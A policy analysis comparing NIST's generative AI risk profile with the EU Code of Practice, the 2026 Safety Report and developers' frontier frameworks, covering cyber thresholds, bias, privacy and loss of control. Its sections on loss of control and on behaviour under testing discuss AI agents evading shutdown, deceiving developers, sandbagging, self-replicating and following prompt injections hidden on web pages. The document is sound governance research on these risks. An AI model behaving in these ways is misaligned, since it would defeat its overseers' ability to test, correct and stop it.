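| Heightened marginal risk | Unclear, since people also find false claims through search engines | Yes, since making a realistic fake nude used to take skill |
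| Severity and scale | Usually low, since most errors affect few people | Depends on whether separate cases count together |
| Credible path to extreme harm | Weak, unless a critical system relies on a model without checks | Weak, unless many separate cases can amount to extreme harm |
| Velocity and irreversibility | Low in most cases, since people can correct a false statement | High, since victims can rarely get every copy of an image removed |

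There are strong reasons to leave out confabulation. It fails most of the test, and a capability threshold would be unsuitable for a problem that has generally become less common as models have improved.

Abusive imagery is harder to rule out. Judging by the survey cited in the Safety Report, it affects enough people that it could easily meet the Frontier Model Forum's description of catastrophic potential, "severe harm to many people". It clearly falls short only if the harm has to come from a single event, and the Forum's definition doesn't mention that condition.

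A better reason for leaving out abusive imagery is that frameworks are meant largely for dangers that haven't appeared yet. Such imagery is already common and doesn't require a frontier model, so developers can study real cases and block it now. This justifies covering it in a different policy, but doesn't show that the harm is small.

### How strong the commitments are

METR recorded whether a policy contained each element, so a vague promise and a detailed procedure could count equally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is more demanding. It scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supports each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

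Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated an overall "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score an imaginary company would get if it adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
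| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The low scores are harder to excuse because at least one developer had already made each of the commitments that count towards the 54%. Still, AI risk management is young, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. The scores also measure companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do, and the scoring involved subjective judgement. Anthropic's 34% predates its complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026.

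None of these figures measures coverage of the NIST profile. A company could score well by managing three risks thoroughly and ignoring nine others. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which is the most relevant result for a crosswalk. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers research emerging risks, and it suggests using the four features to screen them. But few developers seem to have committed to such research in their frameworks, so a typical framework has no reliable process for adding harms that aren't already on the developer's list. The EU Code, by contrast, requires a search for further risks.

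Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving them a measurable meaning, and many left themselves discretion with phrases like "as appropriate". Several measured risk relative to their competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lead all of them to weaken their standards together.

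OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Two models with the same abilities could therefore have different safeguards, depending on what competitors had released, and a crosswalk that records only the threshold would not show this difference.

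### NVIDIA and discrimination

NVIDIA is the only one of the eight developers to name discrimination as a frontier risk. It may have borrowed from the EU Code's second draft, since its list has four of the draft's five risks, including "unlawful discrimination at-scale", and omits only loss of human oversight.

According to METR, NVIDIA's risk categories depend on a model's abilities, its intended use and its level of autonomy. Intended use is relevant to the risk of discrimination. A biased model may do little harm when it summarises meeting notes, but using it to rank job applicants may be illegal. A capability threshold alone would not distinguish these cases, because the model's abilities are the same in both.

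Cohere, one of the twelve companies METR compared, takes a similar approach. Its framework covers illegal discriminatory outcomes, malware, child sexual exploitation and insecure code. METR notes that both companies emphasise risks in particular domains instead of focusing only on catastrophes. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, which are presumably more concerned about discrimination claims than about catastrophic risks.

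NIST's Harmful Bias or Homogenization category is broader than NVIDIA's. It also covers speech recognisers that work badly for some accents, even where this is legal, and models whose answers are too uniform.

NVIDIA's framework matches more NIST categories than any of the other seven developers' frameworks, so a coverage score based on domain names would rank it first. That score would overstate the match, because METR found no capability thresholds in NVIDIA's framework, and most frameworks rely on them for their force. METR did find conditions for halting development, but none for halting a release.

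### Information Security and cyber offence

NIST's Information Security category covers both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI, which developers treat separately. Most developers set a threshold for a model's ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks, and they treat attacks on the model as a problem for company security.

Cyberattack thresholds can vary considerably even within one framework, as OpenAI's two do. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

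A model reaches Critical if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

The next table compares these thresholds with the other lists. For OpenAI, "yes" means a model with the ability described would reach the threshold.

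| Case | NIST: Information Security | EU Code: cyber offence | Safety Report: cyberattacks | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster uses a model to write one phishing email | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Expert hackers work twice as fast with a model but direct every step | Yes | Probably | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| A model breaks into hundreds of fairly secure company networks by itself, using familiar methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
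| A model finds unknown flaws in many well-defended power and hospital systems and writes working attacks by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker hides instructions on a web page, and a company's AI agent follows them and leaks files | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

The expert hackers are the most difficult case. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold vague and objects that it requires "automating", because models might massively help human attackers before they automate anything. This reading is slightly too strict. OpenAI wrote "including by automating", which leaves room for other ways to remove a bottleneck, although automation is the only one it describes.

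OpenAI's other framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, strengthens the objection. The lowest of its three cyber tiers includes "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" that use known methods. OpenAI's examples for this tier include coordinated campaigns against multiple organisations. A model could apparently give human attackers considerable help and still be in the lowest tier.

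The critique also offers a reason to worry less. If people can use a model only through the developer's own service, small attacks will probably come to light before large ones, and the developer can withdraw the model. This argument is sensible for such models, but a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, proposes a much more precise threshold than OpenAI's. A model reaches it by succeeding half the time on cyber challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Two testers would be much more likely to agree on this than on what counts as a "bottleneck". But a challenge isn't a real network with people defending it, so the score may not show how dangerous the model would be in practice. The score also measures what the model can do alone, so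 this threshold too could miss models that help expert hackers. METR suggests that developers may want additional tiers for help to human attackers.

Developers deal with attacks on their own models mainly by protecting the weights. OpenAI lists encryption, approval by more than one person, staff screening and simulated break-ins, among other measures. Its security programme also covers training data and customer data. Weights get special attention because a thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring and may be able to remove its safeguards. Frameworks therefore treat theft as a way for other dangers to escape the developer's control, and do not give it a capability threshold of its own.

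An exemption in the EU Code shows that its security requirements are meant to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. As METR's template reflects, the requirements don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. Stealing the weaker model would give a criminal no new abilities. The exemption would be odd if the requirements were meant to protect the people whose data the model handles.

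Protecting the weights would not help the company in the table's last row, because the attacker only needs the agent to read a web page. NIST's category covers this risk, but a hospital or bank that uses AI agents can't assume that the developer's cyber threshold does too. Such an organization needs its own tests, and probably limits on which files an agent can open.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the company evidently takes the risk seriously. Its Frontier Compliance Framework has tiers for evaluating models' cyber abilities, and in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal obligations for frontier developers that would include testing for offensive cyber operations. The Responsible Scaling Policy's very high bar for "catastrophic" may help explain why it omits cyberattacks.

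### Harms that developers handle in other documents

A developer might object that comparing NIST's profile with frontier frameworks is unfair, because companies deal with most everyday harms elsewhere. Usage policies set rules for customers, model specifications describe how a model should behave, and system cards report test results for a particular model. Anthropic says it addresses harms that its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't cover through its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

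This objection is largely correct. The company policies that Zeng and colleagues scored were mostly rules of this kind, and several developers had high coverage. An empty row in a framework comparison therefore means only that the developer hasn't set a capability threshold for that harm. The developer may still address the harm elsewhere, and the practical effect of the missing threshold depends on what it commits to in its other documents.

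OpenAI, for example, replaced its persuasion threshold with a ban on political manipulation and investigations of misuse. It also studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being, works to prevent bias in its products, helps run an industry group on content provenance, and has supported state provenance bills in Florida and California. These activities relate to Information Integrity, Human-AI Configuration, and Harmful Bias or Homogenization, three NIST categories that OpenAI's thresholds don't cover.

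| | Cybersecurity | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability that triggers action | High and Critical | None |
| Testing before release | Required for every frontier model | Continuing research, with no required test |
| Safeguards | Stronger ones at each threshold | Usage rules and monitoring, with no link to a model's ability |
| Release decision | Depends on whether safeguards are sufficient | No condition for withholding a model |
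| Public reporting | Test results for each major release | Separate studies and reports on misuse |

The persuasion policy's most important omission is a condition for withholding a model. If OpenAI's next model were twice as persuasive as its last, the ban on political manipulation would stay the same, and the policy would not require the company to delay the release. Usage rules also depend on catching people who break them, and an influence campaign might reach many voters before OpenAI closed the campaign's accounts.

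OpenAI makes a serious case for this approach, arguing that monitoring after release is a better response to influence operations than testing beforehand because much of the risk depends on how people use a model. But the EU Code requires measurable tiers for every systemic risk a provider identifies, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The public summary of the EU framework OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties sets out tiers for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for manipulation, though the full version may contain them.

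For many NIST categories, a usage policy is probably a better tool than a capability threshold. Small, old models can write hateful leaflets, so a threshold for the most capable models would come far too late. A usage policy can apply to every model a company offers. The lack of a threshold matters more for harms that could get much worse as models improve, such as persuasion and perhaps emotional dependence. Usage policies are also much less effective for models that people can download, because the developer can't see what users do with them or cut off their access.

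A crosswalk can include both capability thresholds and other treatment in separate columns. For OpenAI's treatment of Information Integrity, the "capability threshold" column would read "none in the Preparedness Framework", and the "other treatment" column would read "usage rules, research and monitoring, with no condition for withholding a model".

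## Frontier risks the NIST profile leaves out

Developers' frameworks cover few of NIST's categories, but they cover some dangers that fall outside all twelve of NIST's definitions. These include loss of control and the automation of AI research, where AI does much of the work of building better AI. Developers also worry about models that behave differently when they are being tested, because this could make tests understate every other risk.

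### The nearest passages in the profile

The phrase "loss of control" doesn't appear in the profile's definitions or suggested actions, but a few passages come close.

| Frontier risk | Nearest passages | NIST's tags | What they don't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007); make sure systems can be deactivated (GV-1.7-001); set criteria for deactivation (MG-2.4-004) | Information Security on all three; CBRN, Information Integrity, and Value Chain on some | A system that evades or resists deactivation |
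| AI research automation | Use generative AI to help test other AI systems (Appendix A) | None | Any danger from AI speeding up AI development |
| Different behaviour in tests | Evaluate systems in real-world scenarios (MS-4.2-002) | Human-AI Configuration; Confabulation; Information Security | A model that responds to the test itself |

In its actions on deactivation, NIST assumes that a system stops when somebody turns it off. It concentrates on what the organisation should plan, such as who must be told about an incident, when to shut a system down and what its users should do without it. These plans would also help in a loss of control emergency, since a company that has never decided who can shut down an agent will probably be slow to do it. But a company could follow all of this advice without checking whether its agents can get around a shutdown.

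These actions are also hard to find because most of their tags are for Information Security. One action in that area (MS-2.7-001) lists "autonomous agents" among the threats to assess, between reverse engineering and model theft. NIST doesn't explain whether these are an attacker's agents or the organisation's own.

NIST discusses deception under Confabulation, noting that a language model could falsely claim to be human or present invented reasoning that makes a wrong answer more convincing. It calls the extent to which models can deceive people an emerging area of study. These examples involve deceiving a user, but in a loss of control scenario the model would more likely deceive the developer or operator, who would otherwise step in.

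NIST warns that laboratory results may not carry over to real use, because benchmarks are narrow, small changes in a prompt can change the answer, and people use these systems in many different ways. Developers worry about a slightly different problem, which is that a model may be able to tell a test from real use. A broader set of tests would help with the problems NIST describes, but not with a model that can still tell the difference. Monitoring after release could help with both, so an organisation that follows NIST's advice might notice the problem that worries developers without looking for it.

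Automated AI research is the frontier risk with the weakest match in the NIST profile. NIST says that AI-led testing of AI systems can cost less than using human testers alone. Such testing is a small part of automated AI research, but NIST discusses it only as a useful method.

### The evidence rule

NIST says it omitted these risks because the profile focuses on risks that had "an existing empirical evidence base" when NIST wrote it, and sets aside "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future" generative AI systems.

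The risk overview in the April 2024 draft had no such rule. NIST added it in the same revision that cut misalignment and deceptive behaviour from Human-AI Configuration, so the two changes are probably connected.

In the draft, NIST cited an experiment in which researchers taught a model to give deceptive outputs, and the model kept giving them after the researchers applied standard safety techniques. The final text drops this experiment, though its reference list still includes a survey of examples of AI deception. Because the researchers created the deception themselves, the experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove deceptive behaviour, but not that ordinary training produces it.

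### Whether NIST applied the rule evenly

NIST gives CBRN its own category but not deception by AI systems, even though it acknowledges that some of the CBRN capabilities it describes are beyond existing tools. Its discussion of CBRN opens with the words "In the future", and the studies it cites found that AI gave attackers minimal help.

The rule could mean two things, and neither produces the list that NIST published. If it requires only that people have studied a risk, whatever they found, CBRN would qualify, but so would deception, given the experiment in the draft. If it requires evidence that current systems pose the risk, deception would arguably fail that test in 2024, but so would much of the CBRN category.

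NIST may have included CBRN despite thin evidence because a biological attack could kill a great many people. That is a good reason, but it would also be a reason to include loss of control. A better defence is that governments have dealt with CBRN weapons for decades, so NIST could rely on solid knowledge of how they cause harm, even though the evidence on AI's contribution was weak. Loss of control has no comparable history. This probably justifies treating the two differently, but it isn't the rule NIST stated.

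The demand for evidence also affects NIST's advice on whistleblowers. NIST recommends protecting those who reasonably believe that their organisation is breaking the law, has already caused harm, or poses a "specific and empirically well-substantiated negative risk to public safety" (GV-2.1-005). An employee who saw early, ambiguous signs that an unreleased model was evading oversight might not qualify for this protection.

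### What the executive order named

The order that led to the profile had already mentioned the evasion of human control. In a footnote, NIST quotes Executive Order 14110's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" as a model that is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is applicable in many contexts. NIST's quotation stops there, but the order's sentence continues. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of how a model could do this:

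- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

NIST has a category for weapons and a category for cyberattacks, but none for the evasion of control.

The shortened quotation is misleading because it makes any large general-purpose model "dual-use", however harmless. But NIST probably didn't shorten it to hide the last example, because the cut also removes the other two, which NIST covers at length, and the April draft ends the definition at the same point.

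The order didn't require NIST to cover all three dangers in this profile either. A separate provision called for guidelines on dual-use models. But the definition shows that the US government treated evasion of control as a policy concern nine months before NIST published a list that omitted it.

### How the other lists define loss of control

The EU Code's test is whether people can still "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The full entry, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, lists possible origins of the risk, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed.

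The 2026 Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, uses a stricter definition of loss of control: one or more systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition because it limits the term to catastrophic or existential risks, which need a different response from lesser failures.

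*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts a situation as loss of control only if people have "no clear path to regaining control". The term covers cases where people passively give control away as well as cases where AI systems undermine it. The paper adds that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

These definitions all use the word "control" without defining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that existing work often doesn't explain what control is or what people would lose. It also argues that enough disruption could make people lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, faulty AI agents could corrupt a power company's records so badly that its staff could no longer run the grid, even though no agent was running it either.

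The next table applies the definitions to four cases. Its last column uses the term "control incident", which US government guidance of October 2026 uses for significant actions that AI agents take without instruction and that break the limits set by their operator.

| Case | EU Code | 2026 Safety Report | Singapore Consensus | US "control incident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent contacts an outside company without permission, and staff stop it within a minute | Doubtful | No | No | Yes, if significant |
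| An agent follows instructions that an attacker hid on a web page, and leaks files | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Agents copy themselves to outside computers, and nobody can find every copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A government hands so many decisions to AI that it can no longer take them back | Doubtful | Probably | Yes | No |

Only the leaked files clearly fit a NIST category, Information Security. Whether the first case counts under the EU list depends on how strictly you read "reliably". One lapse might show that the operator can't reliably direct the model, but a provider could reasonably answer that staff shut the agent down as intended. The Safety Report's definition excludes the case because regaining control was easy.

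In the last case, people could lose control without any AI system rebelling. The systems might do exactly what officials ask, so there would be no uninstructed action to report, and a test for deception or resistance to shutdown would not detect a problem.

Developers' frameworks assess the risk by what a model can do. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets a threshold for a model with enough situational awareness and stealth that, without extra safeguards, the company could no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control. As with CBRN, the developer needs evidence to dismiss the risk, while NIST would include it only if there were evidence for it.

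OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no tracked category for loss of control as a whole. It lists several related abilities, including long-range autonomy, self-replication and undermining safeguards, as research categories, which have no thresholds yet. Only the company's Frontier Governance Framework covers loss of control directly. Anthropic's nearest threshold is for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

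### How they treat AI research automation

Automated research could speed up safety work, but it could also bring dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving less time to test for them, and fewer people might understand how the newest models were built. It is a source of risk rather than a harm in itself, but NIST could still have included it, since its Value Chain and Component Integration category also covers a source of risk.

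| Document | How it treats AI research automation |
|---|---|
| NIST profile | No category |
| EU Code | A capability that can be a source of systemic risk; autonomously creating or improving AI is also a possible origin of loss of control |
| 2026 Safety Report | Not one of its eight risks |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
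| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Critical | The model can fully automate AI research, or has made progress about five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | One threshold for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and another for one that can do the work of any Google team improving AI at a similar cost |

Anthropic also has a threshold for automated research, so all three of these developers single out a risk that NIST doesn't mention. The EU Code requires providers to consider research automation when they look for sources of systemic risk, but doesn't include it among its four specified risks. A crosswalk that lists only those four will leave it out.

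The Code also requires a provider to send the EU's AI Office a report on a model before putting it on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's edition, this report must describe how people have used the model, and expect to use it, to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The AI Office could therefore learn that a company's AI was doing much of the company's research, even if the company saw no systemic risk in that.

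OpenAI's Critical threshold can be met in two ways, which OpenAI calls a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a whole generation of improvement arriving in roughly four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace continuing for several months. The lagging indicator is better evidence because it measures what happened instead of predicting it from tests. But a company that waited for it would already have had several months of extremely fast progress before the threshold applied.

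### What evidence each list asks for

Bengio and colleagues write that a loss of control would require AI systems to have the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. They report early signs of these capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss is.

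*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes a similar distinction. There is evidence of today's systems using limited control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios, but it concerns particular components of the risk and doesn't show that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

Loss of control is a specified risk in the EU Code, so providers have to carry out the full assessment, including tests of the model's capabilities and propensities, whatever the evidence. Their estimate of the risk can be a rough label such as "moderate", and they can conclude that it is low.

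All of this testing becomes less reliable if models behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The EU Code lists a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated as a source of risk. It also requires evaluators to minimise the chance of deception during tests, including "sandbagging", where a model performs below its real ability. OpenAI lists sandbagging as another of its research categories.

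A low score is normally evidence that a model is safe, but it is much weaker evidence if the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). An organisation that requires evidence of a risk before investigating it could therefore be reassured by low scores that it should distrust.

### The argument over the evidence rule

NIST had good reasons for some kind of rule. Its readers include hospitals, banks and small companies with limited time and money, and a list of every imaginable danger would be useless to them. NIST describes the science of measuring AI risks as generally immature, so it would have struggled to offer tested advice on hypothetical ones. The rule also made the profile easier to explain. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, presented the profile as help with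 "specific known risks".

Ordinary deployers can't do much about some frontier risks. A hospital, for example, can't stop an AI company from automating its research. But that alone doesn't justify leaving these risks out of the profile, because NIST has a CBRN category even though a hospital can't test whether a model would help make a nerve agent. Deployers can also do more about loss of control than they could in 2024, since a hospital that uses agents can decide what they may access and who can stop them.

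The main objection to a rule like this is that it excludes severe risks until they happen. That is tolerable when people can repair the damage and learn from it, but it is a bad way to handle irreversible harm because the decisive evidence would come only after the disaster.

The rule also fits awkwardly with NIST's definition of risk as likelihood combined with severity. Suppose one danger has a one in a thousand chance of harming ten million people, and another is certain to harm 5,000. If you multiply likelihood by severity, the unlikely danger is twice as large, with an expected 10,000 people harmed. A defender of NIST could reply that nobody knows even roughly how likely loss of control is, so the calculation can produce almost any answer. I think that is a fair reason not to rank loss of control beside phishing, but not a reason to leave it out of the profile.

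In 2026, several developers disclosed incidents in which their AI agents had acted outside the limits people had set for them. Such evidence would meet even a strict version of NIST's rule. It makes the whole subject much harder to call speculative, though it doesn't show that an irreversible loss of control is likely.

NIST says in the profile's introduction that future revisions "will" include additional risks as evidence indicates them, though it later says only that updates "may" do so. More than two years after publication, the twelve categories have not changed. If NIST adds risks only when there is evidence for them, it needs to revise the list regularly, or the list will reflect only what people could demonstrate in mid-2024.

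On balance, NIST's rule for including risks is defensible, and the problem is mostly how NIST applied it. NIST included CBRN risks based on evidence about their components. The same standard would now admit loss of control, and probably models that behave differently in tests. The case for research automation is less clear, because the evidence would have to show that it creates danger as well as speeding up research. A compromise for such cases, similar to OpenAI's research categories, would be to name and study a risk without yet attaching requirements.

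### Guidance that fills part of the gap

NIST has a separate document for the most capable models, NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The first draft came out on 26 July 2024, the same day as the final profile, and the second in January 2025. No final version appears to have followed, so a crosswalk should cite it as a draft. It is more relevant to developers than the profile is, with advice on anticipating misuse, measuring it and preventing model theft. But misuse requires a person who means to do harm, so an agent that exceeds its limits without anyone's instruction is outside the document's scope.

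Researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity wrote one profile for general-purpose AI and another for AI agents. Both build on NIST's general framework and its four functions, so an organisation that already works with the framework can add them without starting again. Both also address loss of control. They are not NIST publications, though, and a company that follows them shouldn't describe the extra risks as part of NIST's list.

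The closest thing to an official US category came in October 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from NIST's renamed AI centre, CAISSI, and two security agencies. Its definition of an "SI control incident" has three parts:

- One or more AI agents take significant actions.
- Neither the operator nor an attacker instructed them to.
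- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to define the task or to ensure human oversight.

Under the definition, an incident doesn't have to damage anyone outside the organisation, and it can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use. NIST, NSA and CISA also define a near-miss as a case where no incident occurred but there was a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

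An action counts as a control incident only if nobody instructed it, which excludes much of NIST's Information Security category. If an attacker plants instructions that an agent then follows, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed. The guidance also distinguishes control incidents, which originate from an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information. One event can be both, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment could cause a control incident without any breach of computer security.

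The category "control incident" partly overlaps with "loss of control" in the Safety Report. It is much broader in that it includes events that staff correct at once, but narrower in that it excludes cases where people gradually give control away.

NIST followed this with a report on incident management, IR 8621, based on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the report, says it covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST's plans include updating its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and possibly creating new resources for model developers. The bulletin doesn't mention revising the generative AI profile.

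### What remains unfilled

The October guidance defines an event rather than adding a risk to a list. An organisation can use the definition to decide whether something that has already happened counts, but not to estimate how likely such an event is or to decide what level of model ability should prompt stronger safeguards.

Its audience is also narrow. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and say only that the practices "may also apply" to those who deploy such agents. A hospital with a modest scheduling agent still has no NIST risk category for actions the agent takes without being asked.

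Neither the profile nor the new definition covers research automation. If researchers tell an AI system to design its successor and it does so, every action is instructed. Sandbagging might fall under the definition as an uninstructed action that undermines oversight, but the operator might never detect it and so couldn't report it.

A crosswalk should therefore list "no match" in the NIST column for all three risks. A note beside loss of control can cite the profile's actions on deactivation and the October definition, which isn't part of the profile.

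## Harms that NIST lists and the others mostly leave out

The harms missing from the other lists are more ordinary than those missing from NIST's, which mostly concern the newest and most capable models. Five NIST categories have especially weak matches in the other lists: Data Privacy, Environmental Impacts, Harmful Bias or Homogenization, Intellectual Property, and Value Chain and Component Integration. None of the five matches any of the EU Code's four specified risks, but EU law addresses each of them elsewhere, often through rules that bind far more companies than the Code's safety and security chapter does.

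| NIST category | Main place in EU law | 2026 Safety Report | Developers' frontier frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Privacy | Data protection law | Slight overlap with reliability | No threshold |
| Environmental Impacts | Energy figures in the model documentation | No section | No threshold |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Equality law and the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems | Slight overlap with reliability | Named by NVIDIA and Cohere only |
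| Intellectual Property | The Code's Copyright chapter and a public summary of training data | No section | No threshold |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | The Code's Transparency chapter | No section | No threshold |

The last two columns are nearly empty because the Safety Report dropped several of these subjects in 2026 and developers mostly handle them through usage policies and other documents.

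### Data Privacy

NIST is concerned with how developers collect personal data as well as what a model later reveals. Most developers don't disclose exactly what data they trained on, so people can't tell whether theirs was used or consent to its use. The model may then repeat some of that data, or combine facts from different places to infer something sensitive that was never in it. NIST adds that even a wrong inference can do harm. An insurer's chatbot might infer from a customer's questions that she is pregnant, and the company might treat her differently whether or not she is.

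The EU deals with privacy mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to small models as well as large ones. Companies need a legal basis for processing personal data, and the rules are stricter for health data. The Code doesn't replace these rules. One of its recitals, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, describes the safety chapter as "complemented by" other EU laws. A provider that finds no systemic privacy risk in its model still has to comply with the GDPR.

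### Intellectual Property

NIST's discussion of copyright relies on "fair use", the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. EU law gives more weight to whether the owner has objected. Under a 2019 directive, copyright holders can reserve their rights against automated copying for data analysis, which includes much AI training. Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists a matching commitment in the Copyright chapter, under which signatories will have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. If a newspaper marks its website as off limits, the provider should leave it out of the training data. In the US, the newspaper might have to sue for a court to decide whether the copying was fair.

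The copyright commitment applies to all providers of general-purpose models, including those whose models are too weak for the safety chapter to apply. Since 2 August 2025, providers have also been legally required to publish a summary of their training data, even if they never signed the Code, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025). Providers of models already on the EU market by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

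The summary should give copyright holders some limited help. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*, it lists the main data collections and explains other sources in narrative form. A photographer might learn that a developer used a large picture archive, but probably not whether the developer used her photographs.

NIST's category is also broader than the Copyright chapter because it includes trademarks and trade secrets. A crosswalk between the two should mark NIST's category as "broader".

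### Value Chain and Component Integration

Software companies have always depended on other people's components. NIST argues that generative AI makes this riskier because training datasets can be too large for people to check, and because large models are so hard to train that many products reuse the same few. When something goes wrong, it may be hard to tell which component caused it. Some common test datasets also contain wrong labels, so a buyer who compares models by their scores on them may pick the wrong one.

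The EU addresses this mainly through documentation. In Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories commit to giving information to "downstream providers", the companies that build AI systems on the signatories' models. A downstream provider can ask for anything else it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits, and the signatory should normally answer within 14 days. Signatories also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release, which could help someone investigate a fault later.

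The company that builds a product gets this information, but its customers don't have the same right to it. The chapter also exempts many free and open-source models, unless they are capable enough to pose systemic risk. A product built on a small open model could therefore come with very little documentation, and NIST's advice on vetting suppliers would be more useful to the buyer than the Code.

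### Environmental Impacts

NIST cites an estimate that training one language model can emit as much carbon as 300 round-trip flights between New York and San Francisco. It also covers the energy used to run models after training, which varies with the task. Summarizing a text, for example, tends to take more energy than sorting it into a category. Smaller models could reduce this energy use, but NIST found no agreed method for estimating the total.

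Under the EU Code, providers record energy consumption in the Model Documentation Form, which covers both training and use according to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This is much weaker than the EU's treatment of privacy or copyright, because recording energy consumption doesn't limit it. Providers of the most capable models must also consider the environment when they look for systemic risks. Few are likely to conclude that energy use is one, because it depends on a model's size and popularity and isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider could argue otherwise, since companies often get those capabilities by training bigger models.

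### Harmful Bias or Homogenization

NIST's bias category covers stereotyped output, such as generated images that rarely show women as chief executives, and models that work less well for some groups or languages. Deciding when a difference between groups counts as harm can be hard. Suppose a translation tool helps French speakers a lot and Welsh speakers only a little. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them has grown. NIST acknowledges this problem and says it concentrates on examples where AI leaves someone worse off than they would be without it.

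EU law deals with bias mostly at the point of use. Employers can't lawfully discriminate by race or sex, whatever software they use. The AI Act adds duties, such as checking training data for bias, for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment and credit scoring. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so a crosswalk that cites them should record when they take effect.

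Developers of general-purpose models have fewer duties here, and the drafters of the Code removed large-scale discrimination from its list of specified risks. In March 2025, the digital rights organisation CDT (2025) published a joint letter from civil society groups, which objected that the third draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis". The draft listed them for "potential consideration". The final Code goes further and requires providers to consider these rights in their own search for risks. The letter also argued that the draft diverged from the international scientific report on AI safety. That argument would be harder to make now that the report has dropped its section on bias.

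The other lists hardly mention homogenization, the other half of the NIST category. If every large employer screens applicants with the same model, someone whom the model wrongly rejects may be unable to get a job anywhere. NIST calls this kind of shared dependence an "algorithmic monoculture". It could shut the applicant out even if each employer passed a discrimination test.

### A hospital buys a summarising tool

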